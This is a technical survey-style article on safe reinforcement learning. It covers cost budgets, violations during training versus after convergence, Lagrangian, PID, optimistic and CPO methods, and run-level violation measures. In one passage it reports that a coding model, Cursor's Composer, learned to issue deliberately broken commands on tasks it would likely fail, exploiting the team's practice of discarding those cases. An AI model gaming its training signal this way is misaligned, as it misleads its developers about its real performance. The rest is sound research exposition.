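# Measuring safety violations during training and after convergence in safe reinforcement learning

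## Learning under a safety limit and the two times at which safety can be measured

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error and must keep a separate measure of harm under a limit. Researchers can check whether the program stays under the limit during learning or once learning has finished. The results can differ greatly, because a program that ends up safe may have exceeded the limit many times while learning.

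The agent is the program that learns. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so the agent may take different actions in the same state. An episode is one attempt at the task, after which the environment returns to a starting state, and the return is the total reward of the episode. A learning algorithm runs the current policy, then changes it to make the actions that led to high return more likely.

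To learn which actions bring reward, the agent has to explore, which is dangerous because it means trying some actions whose results the agent cannot predict. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm might flail at random and hit a person working nearby.

### A limit on cost

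A designer can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs, but a penalty fixed in advance may be too small. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the best policy. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm handle the trade-off by raising the fine until the car meets that rate.

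In the 2019 paper that accompanied the announcement, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this second approach as the standard for the field. Its mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Besides the reward $r_t$, the environment gives a second number at each step, the cost $c_t$, which registers unsafe behaviour and nothing else. For episodes of $T$ steps the problem is

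$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over random starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. The episodic cost is the sum of costs over one episode. The limit $d$ is the cost budget, the highest expected episodic cost that counts as safe. Some versions discount the sums, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this penalizes later violations less. The version above has no discount, so it weighs every step equally.

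Suppose a robot has to cross a field scattered with hazard zones. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step inside a zone counts as 1 toward a safety limit of 25 per episode (the numbers come from Safety Gym). A robot that reaches this limit in every episode spends 2.5% of its time in hazard zones and still satisfies the constraint. Over 10,000 episodes, it takes 250,000 unsafe steps.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

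Writers on the subject apply the word "unsafe" to several different things, and in the field of hazard zones they come apart.

| What is unsafe | Test in the running example |
|---|---|
| A step | The robot is inside a hazard zone |
| An episode | The robot spends more than 25 steps in hazard zones |
| A policy | Its average over many episodes is more than 25 such steps |
| An irreversible accident | The robot or a bystander suffers harm that nobody can undo; the cost has no special value for this |

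A violation is an episode or a policy over budget. A single unsafe step is not one, since the budget may allow it.

A policy can be safe even though some of its episodes exceed the budget, or unsafe even though most of them stay within it. Suppose one policy avoids hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 200 steps in hazard zones in the tenth. Its expected cost is 20, so the policy is safe, yet every tenth episode is at eight times the budget. Another policy has a cost of 20 in nine episodes out of ten and 120 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 30, so it violates the limit although nine tenths of its episodes are within it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method's safety guarantee applies to the expected cost of each policy, and that an individual run may still exceed the limit. Stricter formulations cap the cost of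 every episode or every step.

Accidents fit the scheme worst. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. In Safety Gym, the hazard zones are circles on the ground with no physical effect, so the robot can drive through them, and its twenty-fifth unsafe step counts the same as its first. On a real hillside, the first unsafe step might wreck the robot. Some researchers have therefore defined safety as never entering a state from which the agent cannot return. Ray and colleagues reject that as a general definition because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

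A different answer is to set the budget to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (*SB-TRPO*, 2025) accept a positive budget for things like wear or resource use, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is "acceptable" and that a limit of 25 makes little sense when any cost represents a catastrophic failure. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means that the probability of an unsafe step is also zero. The first three rows of the table then become equivalent. The fourth is also equivalent if the designer has assigned a cost to every event that could cause an accident.

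### Which policy a measurement describes

Training produces a long sequence of policies. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. In episode $n$, the agent runs policy $\pi_n$ for a fixed number of steps, and then a person resets the robot. The algorithm computes the next policy from the new and old data together. The mistakes that occur during training are those of the policy gathering the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy frozen at some point in training, which researchers can test separately. The final policy is the last in the sequence and usually the one intended for use.

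A training log records every cost the agent incurs while gathering data, but if each policy runs for only one episode, the log holds a single noisy sample of that policy's expected cost. Averaging over several separate test episodes gives a much better estimate, and Vignola and colleagues do this at each training episode. However, these tests do not measure the costs incurred during training, and a tester can switch off the randomness that the agent needs to explore. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended that any measure of safety during exploration include all of the agent's actual experience, not only its behaviour in separate tests.

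An algorithm may train one policy while running a different one in the environment. The algorithm in *SPoRt* (2025) improves a task policy but runs only a modified version of it, which keeps the probability of a safety failure below a chosen bound. The training log records the behavior of the modified policy, so it is not evidence that the task policy would be safe without the modification.

Suppose the robot in the field trains for 10,000 episodes, with an average cost of 100 per episode in the first 2,000 and 20 in the rest. A test of the final policy gives an average cost of 20, which is within budget. During training, however, the robot took 360,000 unsafe steps, more than half of them in the first fifth of the run. Both figures are correct, but neither can be calculated from the other.

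Wachi and colleagues also sort algorithms by when the agent should be safe. One class aims to reach the required level of safety after convergence, when further training hardly changes the policy, and only encourages safety before then. The other also tries to guarantee safety during training. Algorithms for a limit on total cost mostly belong to the first class. *TraCeS* (2025) presents one such algorithm and notes as a limitation that early exploration can produce unsafe episodes. Vignola and colleagues write the stricter requirement as $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every $n$, whereas the usual problem applies the limit only to the policy that training produces at the end. Experiments generally measure safety "after convergence" when the allotted training steps run out, so they use the final policy as a stand-in for the converged one.

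A safety limit can also apply to the training run as a whole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) allows a cap on the number of unsafe episodes the agent may generate before learning has to stop. Some systems have no final policy, and so no period after training in which to measure safety. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) studies an agent whose deployed policy is repeatedly replaced by better ones from a simulator, each of which must first pass a test. Its experiments estimate the expected cost of every policy deployed over the system's lifetime. In one experiment, set on a small frozen lake, each visit to an icy tile adds a cost of 1.

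### Whether training violations matter

For their purposes, Wagner and colleagues judge safety only by the policy that will be deployed. They assume that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting that contains any violations. A simulated robot in a simulated hazard zone harms nobody, and its mistakes are useful. As Ray and colleagues observe, a standard learner that keeps no store of past experience has to keep meeting unsafe events in order to learn about them. Restricting those mistakes in simulation may slow learning or worsen the final policy, and it protects no one. On this view, strict limits belong on the deployed policy, and Wagner and colleagues are stricter there than most, with a budget of zero.

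*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes learning in simulation and then deploying on hardware as a common approach in robotics. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) lists balloon navigation and the control of fusion plasma among its successes. Where no simulator exists, an algorithm can sometimes learn one from data. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared agents trained inside a learned simulator with a standard algorithm trained in the environment the study treated as real. The standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, the unsafe ground in that task, before it reached its best return, while the agents trained in the simulator spent none there during training.

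The opposite case starts from the same figure of 50,000. A capable, unconstrained learner can take that many unsafe steps, and on a road or a factory floor each one would be a real incident. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives collisions and damaged equipment as the likely forms. Ray and colleagues granted in 2019 that violations in a simulator are usually no concern, but they argued that training would move into the real world because good simulators would not always be available, especially for very complex systems and for interactions between AI and people.

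According to As and colleagues, simulators often model tasks with a lot of physical contact or complex visual scenes poorly, so a policy trained in simulation needs further training on the real robot. They carried out more than 100 such training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. They also found that simply continuing to train can ruin a policy that was good in simulation. The agent's estimates of which actions earn high reward are wrong under real physics, so the algorithm reinforces overrated actions, and the next policy ends up in situations the agent knows even less about. They measured reward rather than cost, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that a policy that learned to be safe in a simulator will stay safe during further training.

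A robot that learns on real hardware must also withstand its own exploration. Lupu and colleagues built a four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour, and designed it for heavy wear and easy repair. *Physical Atari* (2026) recommends protective reflexes, so that a learning agent cannot damage its robot. In the race-car experiment of Vignola and colleagues, a training violation is a physical collision, and the cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses when it hits a stack of tyres.

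The shift has gone further with people, at least in software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor train a model on the reactions of live users and release a new version as often as every five hours. They do this because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, which is close to the reason Ray and colleagues gave. The policy that gathers the data is also the product. At one stage the model learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the team had been discarding those cases without penalizing the model. The team corrected this, and it runs tests before each release. No cost budget was involved, but a test of a later version would not show that the fault had occurred.

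The 2019 forecast has come only partly true. Most robot learning is still confined to simulators or fixed data, according to As and colleagues, while some systems that serve people already learn in use. Each position is right about its own cases, which differ in whether learning stops when the policy leaves the simulator. If learning stops then, people outside encounter only the final policy, but if it continues, every policy in the sequence acts on the world.

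The standard benchmarks are simulators too, so the violations they record hurt nobody, and a violation count is mainly useful as a rough forecast of what the algorithm would do on hardware. It is rough because benchmark agents commonly start untrained, while As and colleagues regard learning from scratch on a real robot as unsafe, wasteful and less realistic than starting from a policy trained in simulation. A team that started from such a policy would probably see fewer early violations than the benchmark count suggests, though how many fewer would depend on how closely its simulator matched the robot.

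## Why constrained learners exceed the limit before they converge

The standard algorithms for the constrained problem mostly respond after the agent has exceeded the limit. They raise a penalty while the agent is over the limit, and the penalty becomes large enough only once some excess has built up. The penalty and the policy can then oscillate around the right values for a long time. An agent with no knowledge of its environment also has to learn what is dangerous, whichever algorithm trains it.

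### One update of a Lagrangian method

The most common approach is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. This weight is the multiplier, $\lambda$. In symbols, the method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

A fixed weight can be too large as well as too small. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot earned high reward but incurred a very high cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn reward.

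Each update of a Lagrangian method has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm averages the episodic costs in the batch to estimate $J_c(\pi_k)$.
3. It changes the policy to increase $J_r-\lambda_k J_c$, usually by a limited amount.
4. It multiplies the excess over the budget by a step size $\eta$ and adds the result to the multiplier, which may not fall below zero.

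OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, gives the last step as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

Without the floor at zero, a long spell under budget would make the multiplier negative, and the algorithm would start to reward unsafe steps.

A large multiplier can make step 3 change the policy too much at once. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda=1.5$, reward has a weight of 0.4 and cost a weight of 0.6. The division does not change which policy is best for a given multiplier.

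The multiplier changes only once per batch, and batches are large. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for the simpler robots in Safety Gym. An unsafe policy therefore runs for 30 episodes before the algorithm makes any correction.

### How much excess cost the multiplier needs

Suppose the learner stays within budget only once the multiplier has reached some value $L$. If the multiplier starts at zero and the floor never comes into play, adding up the updates gives

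$$\lambda_K=\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_K=L\;\;\text{requires}\;\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)=\frac{L}{\eta}.$$

Achiam derives the same relation in continuous time, where the multiplier equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the integral of past excess cost. The multiplier can therefore reach $L$ only if the agent has exceeded its budget by a total of $L/\eta$.

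For example, a policy with a cost of 100 per episode exceeds a budget of 25 by 75. With a step size of 0.005, each update adds $0.005\times 75=0.375$ to the multiplier, so it takes four updates to reach $L=1.5$. The excess over those four updates is 300, or $L/\eta$, if each policy is counted once. But each policy runs for 30 episodes, so over the 120 episodes the agent incurs a total cost of 12,000, which is 9,000 more than the 3,000 the budget allows.

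A policy whose cost is closer to the budget does not reduce this total. With an excess of 30 per episode, the multiplier takes ten updates to reach 1.5, and the agent again incurs 9,000 units of cost above budget. Larger batches give a better estimate of the cost, but at the same step size they increase the total in proportion to batch size.

The floor at zero cannot lower the requirement either. While the multiplier is at zero, episodes under budget do not offset later excess. Once it is positive, they reduce it, and more excess is needed to raise it again. The policies that exceed the budget therefore have a total excess of at least $L/\eta$.

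This arithmetic assumes plain gradient updates. Many implementations instead update the multiplier with an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the excess is steady, the multiplier then moves by about the optimizer's step size at each update, however large the excess is. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier takes about 30 updates to reach 1.5. An excess of 75 per episode then produces about 67,500 units above budget, and an excess of 5 produces about 4,500. The total therefore grows with the excess per episode under Adam, whereas plain updates give the same total in both cases. Adam also averages recent gradients, so the multiplier can keep rising for a few updates after the cost has dropped below the budget.

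A higher starting value $\lambda_0$ shortens the wait, because the required excess falls to $(L-\lambda_0)/\eta$. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 in two simple tasks. The agents stayed within the limit, but their returns could be much lower. OmniSafe describes the same trade-off for the starting value and the step size, where high settings can reduce the agent's reward and low ones can lead to violations.

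The required multiplier also changes during training. In the circle task of Achiam and colleagues, an agent trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then jumped because running made unsafe behaviour more rewarding, which raised the required multiplier faster than the actual multiplier could rise. Under plain updates, every later increase in $L$ requires further cost above the limit, in the same proportion.

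An agent that starts from a trained policy can still exceed the limit. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) notes that a policy learned from stored data comes without a matching multiplier. A multiplier that is too small cannot bring the cost down, and one that is too large stops the agent from exploring actions that might earn more reward.

The scale of the rewards also affects how much a learner exceeds the limit. If a designer makes all rewards 10 times as large, the multiplier that balances them against cost must also be 10 times as large. With the same step size, the agent has to accumulate 10 times as much cost above the limit before the multiplier reaches that value. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. In a simple Safety Gym task, training then went almost identically with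 rewards at a tenth, one and ten times their original size.

### Why cost and multiplier oscillate

A larger step size reduces $L/\eta$, but proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have generally required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this slower change allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The proofs also concern only the end of training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that before then, the current multiplier may still lead to an unsafe policy.

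The multiplier also tends to overshoot. It rises while the cost is above budget, even if the cost is already falling quickly. It therefore peaks when the cost crosses the budget, usually well above the value needed, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then declines until the cost has climbed back to the budget. By then the multiplier is too low, and the cost exceeds the budget again.

Stooke and colleagues recorded this cycle in DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards. With a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Such a lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

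The mathematics resembles that of a weight on a spring. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f$ the loss to minimize (here, negative reward) and $g$ the excess cost. For a constraint that holds the cost exactly at the budget, continuous-time updates give

$$\ddot{x}+A\,\dot{x}+\eta\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\,\nabla^2 g.$$

The last term pulls the policy towards the budget, more strongly when $\eta$ is larger. The middle term damps this motion if the matrix $A$ is positive definite, meaning that the combined objective curves upward in every direction. This is not guaranteed with a neural network. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* likewise attributes the instability of these methods to the non-convex objective.

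Even with a well-behaved objective, the latest policy may fail to settle. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players follow their gradients with step size $\eta$, each step updates $x\leftarrow x-\eta y$ and $y\leftarrow y+\eta x$, which multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1+\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.1$, the players circle the solution about once every 63 steps and end each lap roughly 37% farther away. The average of the points on a lap is still close to the solution.

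For the constrained problem, standard results in game theory guarantee that the average policy over training converges under suitable update rules, but they do not guarantee that the latest policy does. Using the average policy means picking one of the policies from training at random for each episode. Suppose the budget is 25, and half of those policies have a cost of 0 and half a cost of 50. The average cost is then exactly 25, but the latest policy may have a cost of 50, twice the budget. Averaging the networks' parameters does not reproduce this random mixture of policies, and Moskovitz and colleagues report that it is ineffective.

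Fixing the multiplier at exactly the right value would not solve this either. In the same example, suppose the agent has only two behaviours, a risky one with a cost of 50 and a safe one with a cost of 0. The best policy within a budget of 25 uses each half the time. But the risky behaviour scores higher when the multiplier is below the critical value, and the safe one scores higher when it is above, so a tiny error in the multiplier can switch the best policy's cost between 50 and 0. At the critical value the two behaviours score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even mixture.

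For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the multiplier $\lambda$, so the exact best response is also all-or-nothing, either zero or the highest value the designer allows. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a bang-bang response and propose a multiplier update that avoids it.

Averaging runs can also hide the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. In a single run, the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. When they averaged several runs, the swings cancelled out and the curve looked stable. A smooth average close to the limit is therefore weak evidence that any single run stayed near it.

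### What a larger step size does

A larger step size shortens the first period over budget but makes each correction more abrupt. Achiam and colleagues compared step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 and kept the larger one because it performed better. They warned that an even larger one would make the algorithm overcorrect and the agent too cautious.

Stooke and colleagues tested a much wider range of step sizes, from 0.0001 to 1, in a navigation task with a cost limit of 50. As the step size grew, the swings in cost became smaller and quicker and finally disappeared, but returns declined at the high settings. To find out why, they looked at individual updates in DoggoButton1 with a step size of 0.1. The multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, was jumping between its extremes. As a result, the agent was often learning almost entirely from cost or almost entirely from reward, which lowered its returns.

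### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering. A PID controller responds to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the rate at which the error is changing (derivative). Thermostats and industrial machines commonly use some version of it. Applied to the multiplier, the rule is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big),$$

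where $\Delta$ is the current excess $J_c-d$, $I$ is its running total with a floor at zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The constants set the strength of each term. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the rule is the ordinary Lagrangian update and $K_I$ is its step size.

The proportional term responds immediately. In the earlier example, with an excess of 75, $K_P=0.02$ adds 1.5 to the multiplier at the first update. The integral term alone would have taken four updates to add that much. The proportional term shrinks as the excess shrinks, so the penalty eases before the cost has fallen far below the budget. In the spring equation, it adds friction. Achiam shows that an older technique, which adds a penalty on the squared excess, amounts to the same combination of proportional and integral control.

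The derivative term can act before a violation occurs. Suppose the cost climbs from 10 to 20 with a budget of 25. The excess is $-5$, so the ordinary multiplier would stay at zero. With $K_P=0.02$ and $K_D=0.05$, the new rule gives $-0.1+0.5=0.4$, and the algorithm starts penalizing cost while the policy is still safe. Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms and compare the current cost with its value 15 updates earlier.

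The integral term is still necessary because the proportional and derivative terms are zero once the cost has settled at the budget, so the integral term must supply the whole multiplier $L$. A learner starting from zero must therefore accumulate an excess of $L/K_I$ by the time it converges. Proportional control spreads this excess over more updates in smaller amounts and avoids the repeated overshoots that would add to it. Training may end before the agent has incurred all of the excess.

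The experiments used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in four Safety Gym tasks. In DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues set cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With $K_I=0.01$ and no proportional term, the cost oscillated. Adding $K_P=1$ damped the oscillation at all four limits, and the agent still earned good returns. These limits are looser than the usual budget of 25, and a limit of 200 allows the robot to spend a fifth of its steps in unsafe contact.

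They also summed the amounts by which policies exceeded their limits, without letting safe policies offset unsafe ones. Proportional control lowered this total in all four tasks for values of $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the integral term was so strong that adding proportional control made little difference. In the navigation task with a limit of 50, combining proportional and integral control reached returns that the ordinary method could not match at a similar total excess.

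One test of the derivative term used DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200 and a strong integral term, $K_I=1$. Without the derivative term, the cost overshot the limit both with and without proportional control. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot in both cases. In another test, the limit increased during training, from 10 to 35 in one task and from 50 to 100 in another. Derivative control made the cost rise more slowly towards the new limit, which would have given a person monitoring a real system more time to intervene.

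Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian method on costs recorded during training and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a wheeled robot, PID control had a slightly lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary method. The benefit seems to depend on the task and the settings, and Stooke and colleagues tuned their settings by hand.

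Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that also estimates disturbances, and includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognized difficulty even with a single multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

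### Optimistic updates

PID control changes only the multiplier's update. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that the policy's update has to change as well. Their method, ReLOAD, uses optimistic gradients, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_k = 2\nabla_k-\nabla_{k-1}=\nabla_k+(\nabla_k-\nabla_{k-1}).$$

The added difference is a guess that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. In the $xy$ game, ordinary gradients point at right angles to the direction toward the solution, so the players circle it. Optimistic gradients bend the path inward, so the players reach the solution.

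For the multiplier, the gradient is the excess cost, so the optimistic update adds $\eta$ times the current excess and $\eta$ times its latest change. This is proportional and integral control with both constants equal to $\eta$. The two remedies therefore update the multiplier in largely the same way, but they differ in how they update the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some games the latest values fail to converge if only one player is optimistic. Stabilizing the multiplier is therefore not enough in general, though PID control may still work in a given task.

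ReLOAD proves that the latest policy converges when the policy and the multiplier both use optimistic updates, provided the problem has the convex structure the theory assumes. Neural network policies lack this structure, so the evidence for them is experimental. The guarantee also concerns where training ends. A multiplier that starts at zero still has to build up from excess cost, so ReLOAD addresses the later swings more than the first overshoot.

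### Enforcing the limit at every update

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep each new policy within the limit. CPO computes a new multiplier from the current estimates at each update instead of carrying one over from the last, so it can respond without first accumulating excess over the limit.

The difficulty is that the algorithm must judge a new policy before running it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that data from the current policy cannot give the exact cost of a different one. CPO uses an estimate instead. For each state that the current policy visited, it asks how much the new policy's choice of action would change the expected future cost. This quantity is the cost advantage, $A_c$. CPO then solves

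$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The states $s$ come from the current policy and the actions $a$ from the new one, and $A_r$ is the corresponding advantage for reward. Costs here are discounted, so a cost $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The last condition defines the trust region by keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities below $\delta$.

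The estimate ignores one effect: a new policy also visits different states. A robot that turns slightly more often may end up in a part of the field that the old policy never reached. The trust region limits the resulting error, and Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

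With typical settings the bound is too loose to be useful. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the possible excess is $0.141\times0.99\times0.1/0.0001$, or about 140. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an agent that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so the bound is larger than any violation that could occur. Reducing the possible excess to 1 with the same $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with an exact guarantee, provided that the first policy is safe, but they set it aside because its steps might be too small in practice.

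The bound assumes an algorithm that solves each update exactly with perfect estimates, but practical CPO uses a linear approximation of the cost constraint and estimates the current cost from a finite batch. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 50, for example, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, which is large relative to a budget of 25. The advantages come from a neural network that is still learning. In their more complex tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that one way of estimating the cost advantages greatly exaggerated the cost gradient and led the algorithm to take unsafe steps.

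CPO has two safeguards against these errors. Before accepting an update, it checks the estimated constraint and shortens the step if necessary. If the policy is already so far over the limit that no permitted step would correct it, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. Both safeguards depend on the same estimates, so an update can pass the check and still produce an unsafe policy.

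In the original experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. In most of those tasks, however, Achiam and colleagues had added a safety margin. A second network predicted whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and its prediction counted as extra cost. In Safety Gym, where Achiam left this predictor out, CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. He attributed the failure to error in the cost estimate, because the estimated cost satisfied the constraint and the real cost did not. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) also found that CPO exceeded the limit in all four of its tasks. CPO avoids the wait for a multiplier to build up, but errors in predicting the next policy's behavior limit how accurately it can control cost.

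### Violations of discovery

All of these methods learn about cost by incurring it. A batch with no unsafe steps doesn't show which actions would lead to one, and its estimated cost gradient is zero. A multiplier of 1,000 then has the same effect as a multiplier of zero, and CPO's constraint appears satisfied by a wide margin.

No learner without prior knowledge can explore unfamiliar ground and guarantee that it will avoid hazards. Suppose a robot is placed in one of two fields that are identical except for one patch, which is harmless in the first and hazardous in the second. Until the robot enters the patch, its experience is the same in both fields, so any algorithm will behave the same way in both. If it would explore the patch in the first field, it will enter the hazard in the second. It can avoid this only by staying away from unfamiliar ground in both fields, which means giving up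 any reward there.

A learner that explores has to take some unsafe steps to discover what is unsafe, but these need not put it over budget unless the budget is zero. It may need only a few such steps. The robots in Safety Gym sense hazards from a distance, so what they learn from one hazard can apply to others that look the same. In the worked example, most of the 9,000 units above budget came from the multiplier's slow growth, since the robot had encountered the hazards long before the penalty was large enough to keep it away.

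However, discovery rarely happens only once. An agent that learns to run can reach hazards that it could not reach before, as in the circle task. A learner that discards old data may also return to a hazard it had learned to avoid, because new batches no longer contain examples of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar failure in networks that assign a penalty to each state. As the policy changes, the network can lose the penalties for states that are still dangerous.

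Stored experience can reduce this repetition, but it cannot prevent the first encounter. To avoid that encounter, the learner needs information from another source, such as a description of the hazards, records of earlier accidents or a safe baseline policy, which is known, before learning starts, to keep cost strictly under the budget.

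## Measures of unsafe behaviour over a whole training run

How unsafe a training run looks depends on how researchers reduce thousands of recorded costs to one number. Some measures add up all the cost, some count only the cost above the budget, and some describe the worst episodes. Which of two runs ranks as safer can therefore depend on the measure.

### Eight measures applied to three runs

Suppose a run has $N$ episodes. Episode $n$ uses policy $\pi_n$, lasts $T_n$ steps and has a recorded cost $C_n$. This recorded cost is a noisy estimate of the policy's expected cost, $J_c(\pi_n)$.

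Three invented runs show how the measures differ. Each has ten stages of 100 episodes, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost budget of 25. All episodes in a stage have the same cost. In run A, the cost per episode is 25 throughout. In run B, it alternates between 0 and 50 from one stage to the next. In run C, it is 100, 60 and 30 in the first three stages, 10 in each of the next five and 5 in the last two.

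| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final episodic cost | $J_c(\pi_N)$ | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| Total training cost | $\sum_n C_n$ | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost rate, $\rho_c$ | $\sum_n C_n \big/ \sum_n T_n$ | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Signed violation | $\sum_n \big(J_c(\pi_n)-d\big)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive violation, per episode | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \max\big(0,\,J_c(\pi_n)-d\big)$ | 0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
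| Share of episodes over budget | number of episodes with $C_n>d$, divided by $N$ | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Worst episode | $\max_n C_n$ | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Conditional value at risk (worst fifth) | mean of the $N/5$ largest $C_n$ | 25 | 50 | 80 |

A results table based only on the final policy would rank run C first and run B last. Run B's score is partly luck, because its cost was 0 one stage earlier and it would have ranked first if training had stopped then.

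Total cost, cost rate and signed violation are the same for all three runs. When every episode has the same length $T$, the average signed violation per episode is $T\rho_c-d$, apart from noise. Signed violation and cost rate therefore rank such runs in the same order, and neither distinguishes a steady run from an erratic one with the same total.

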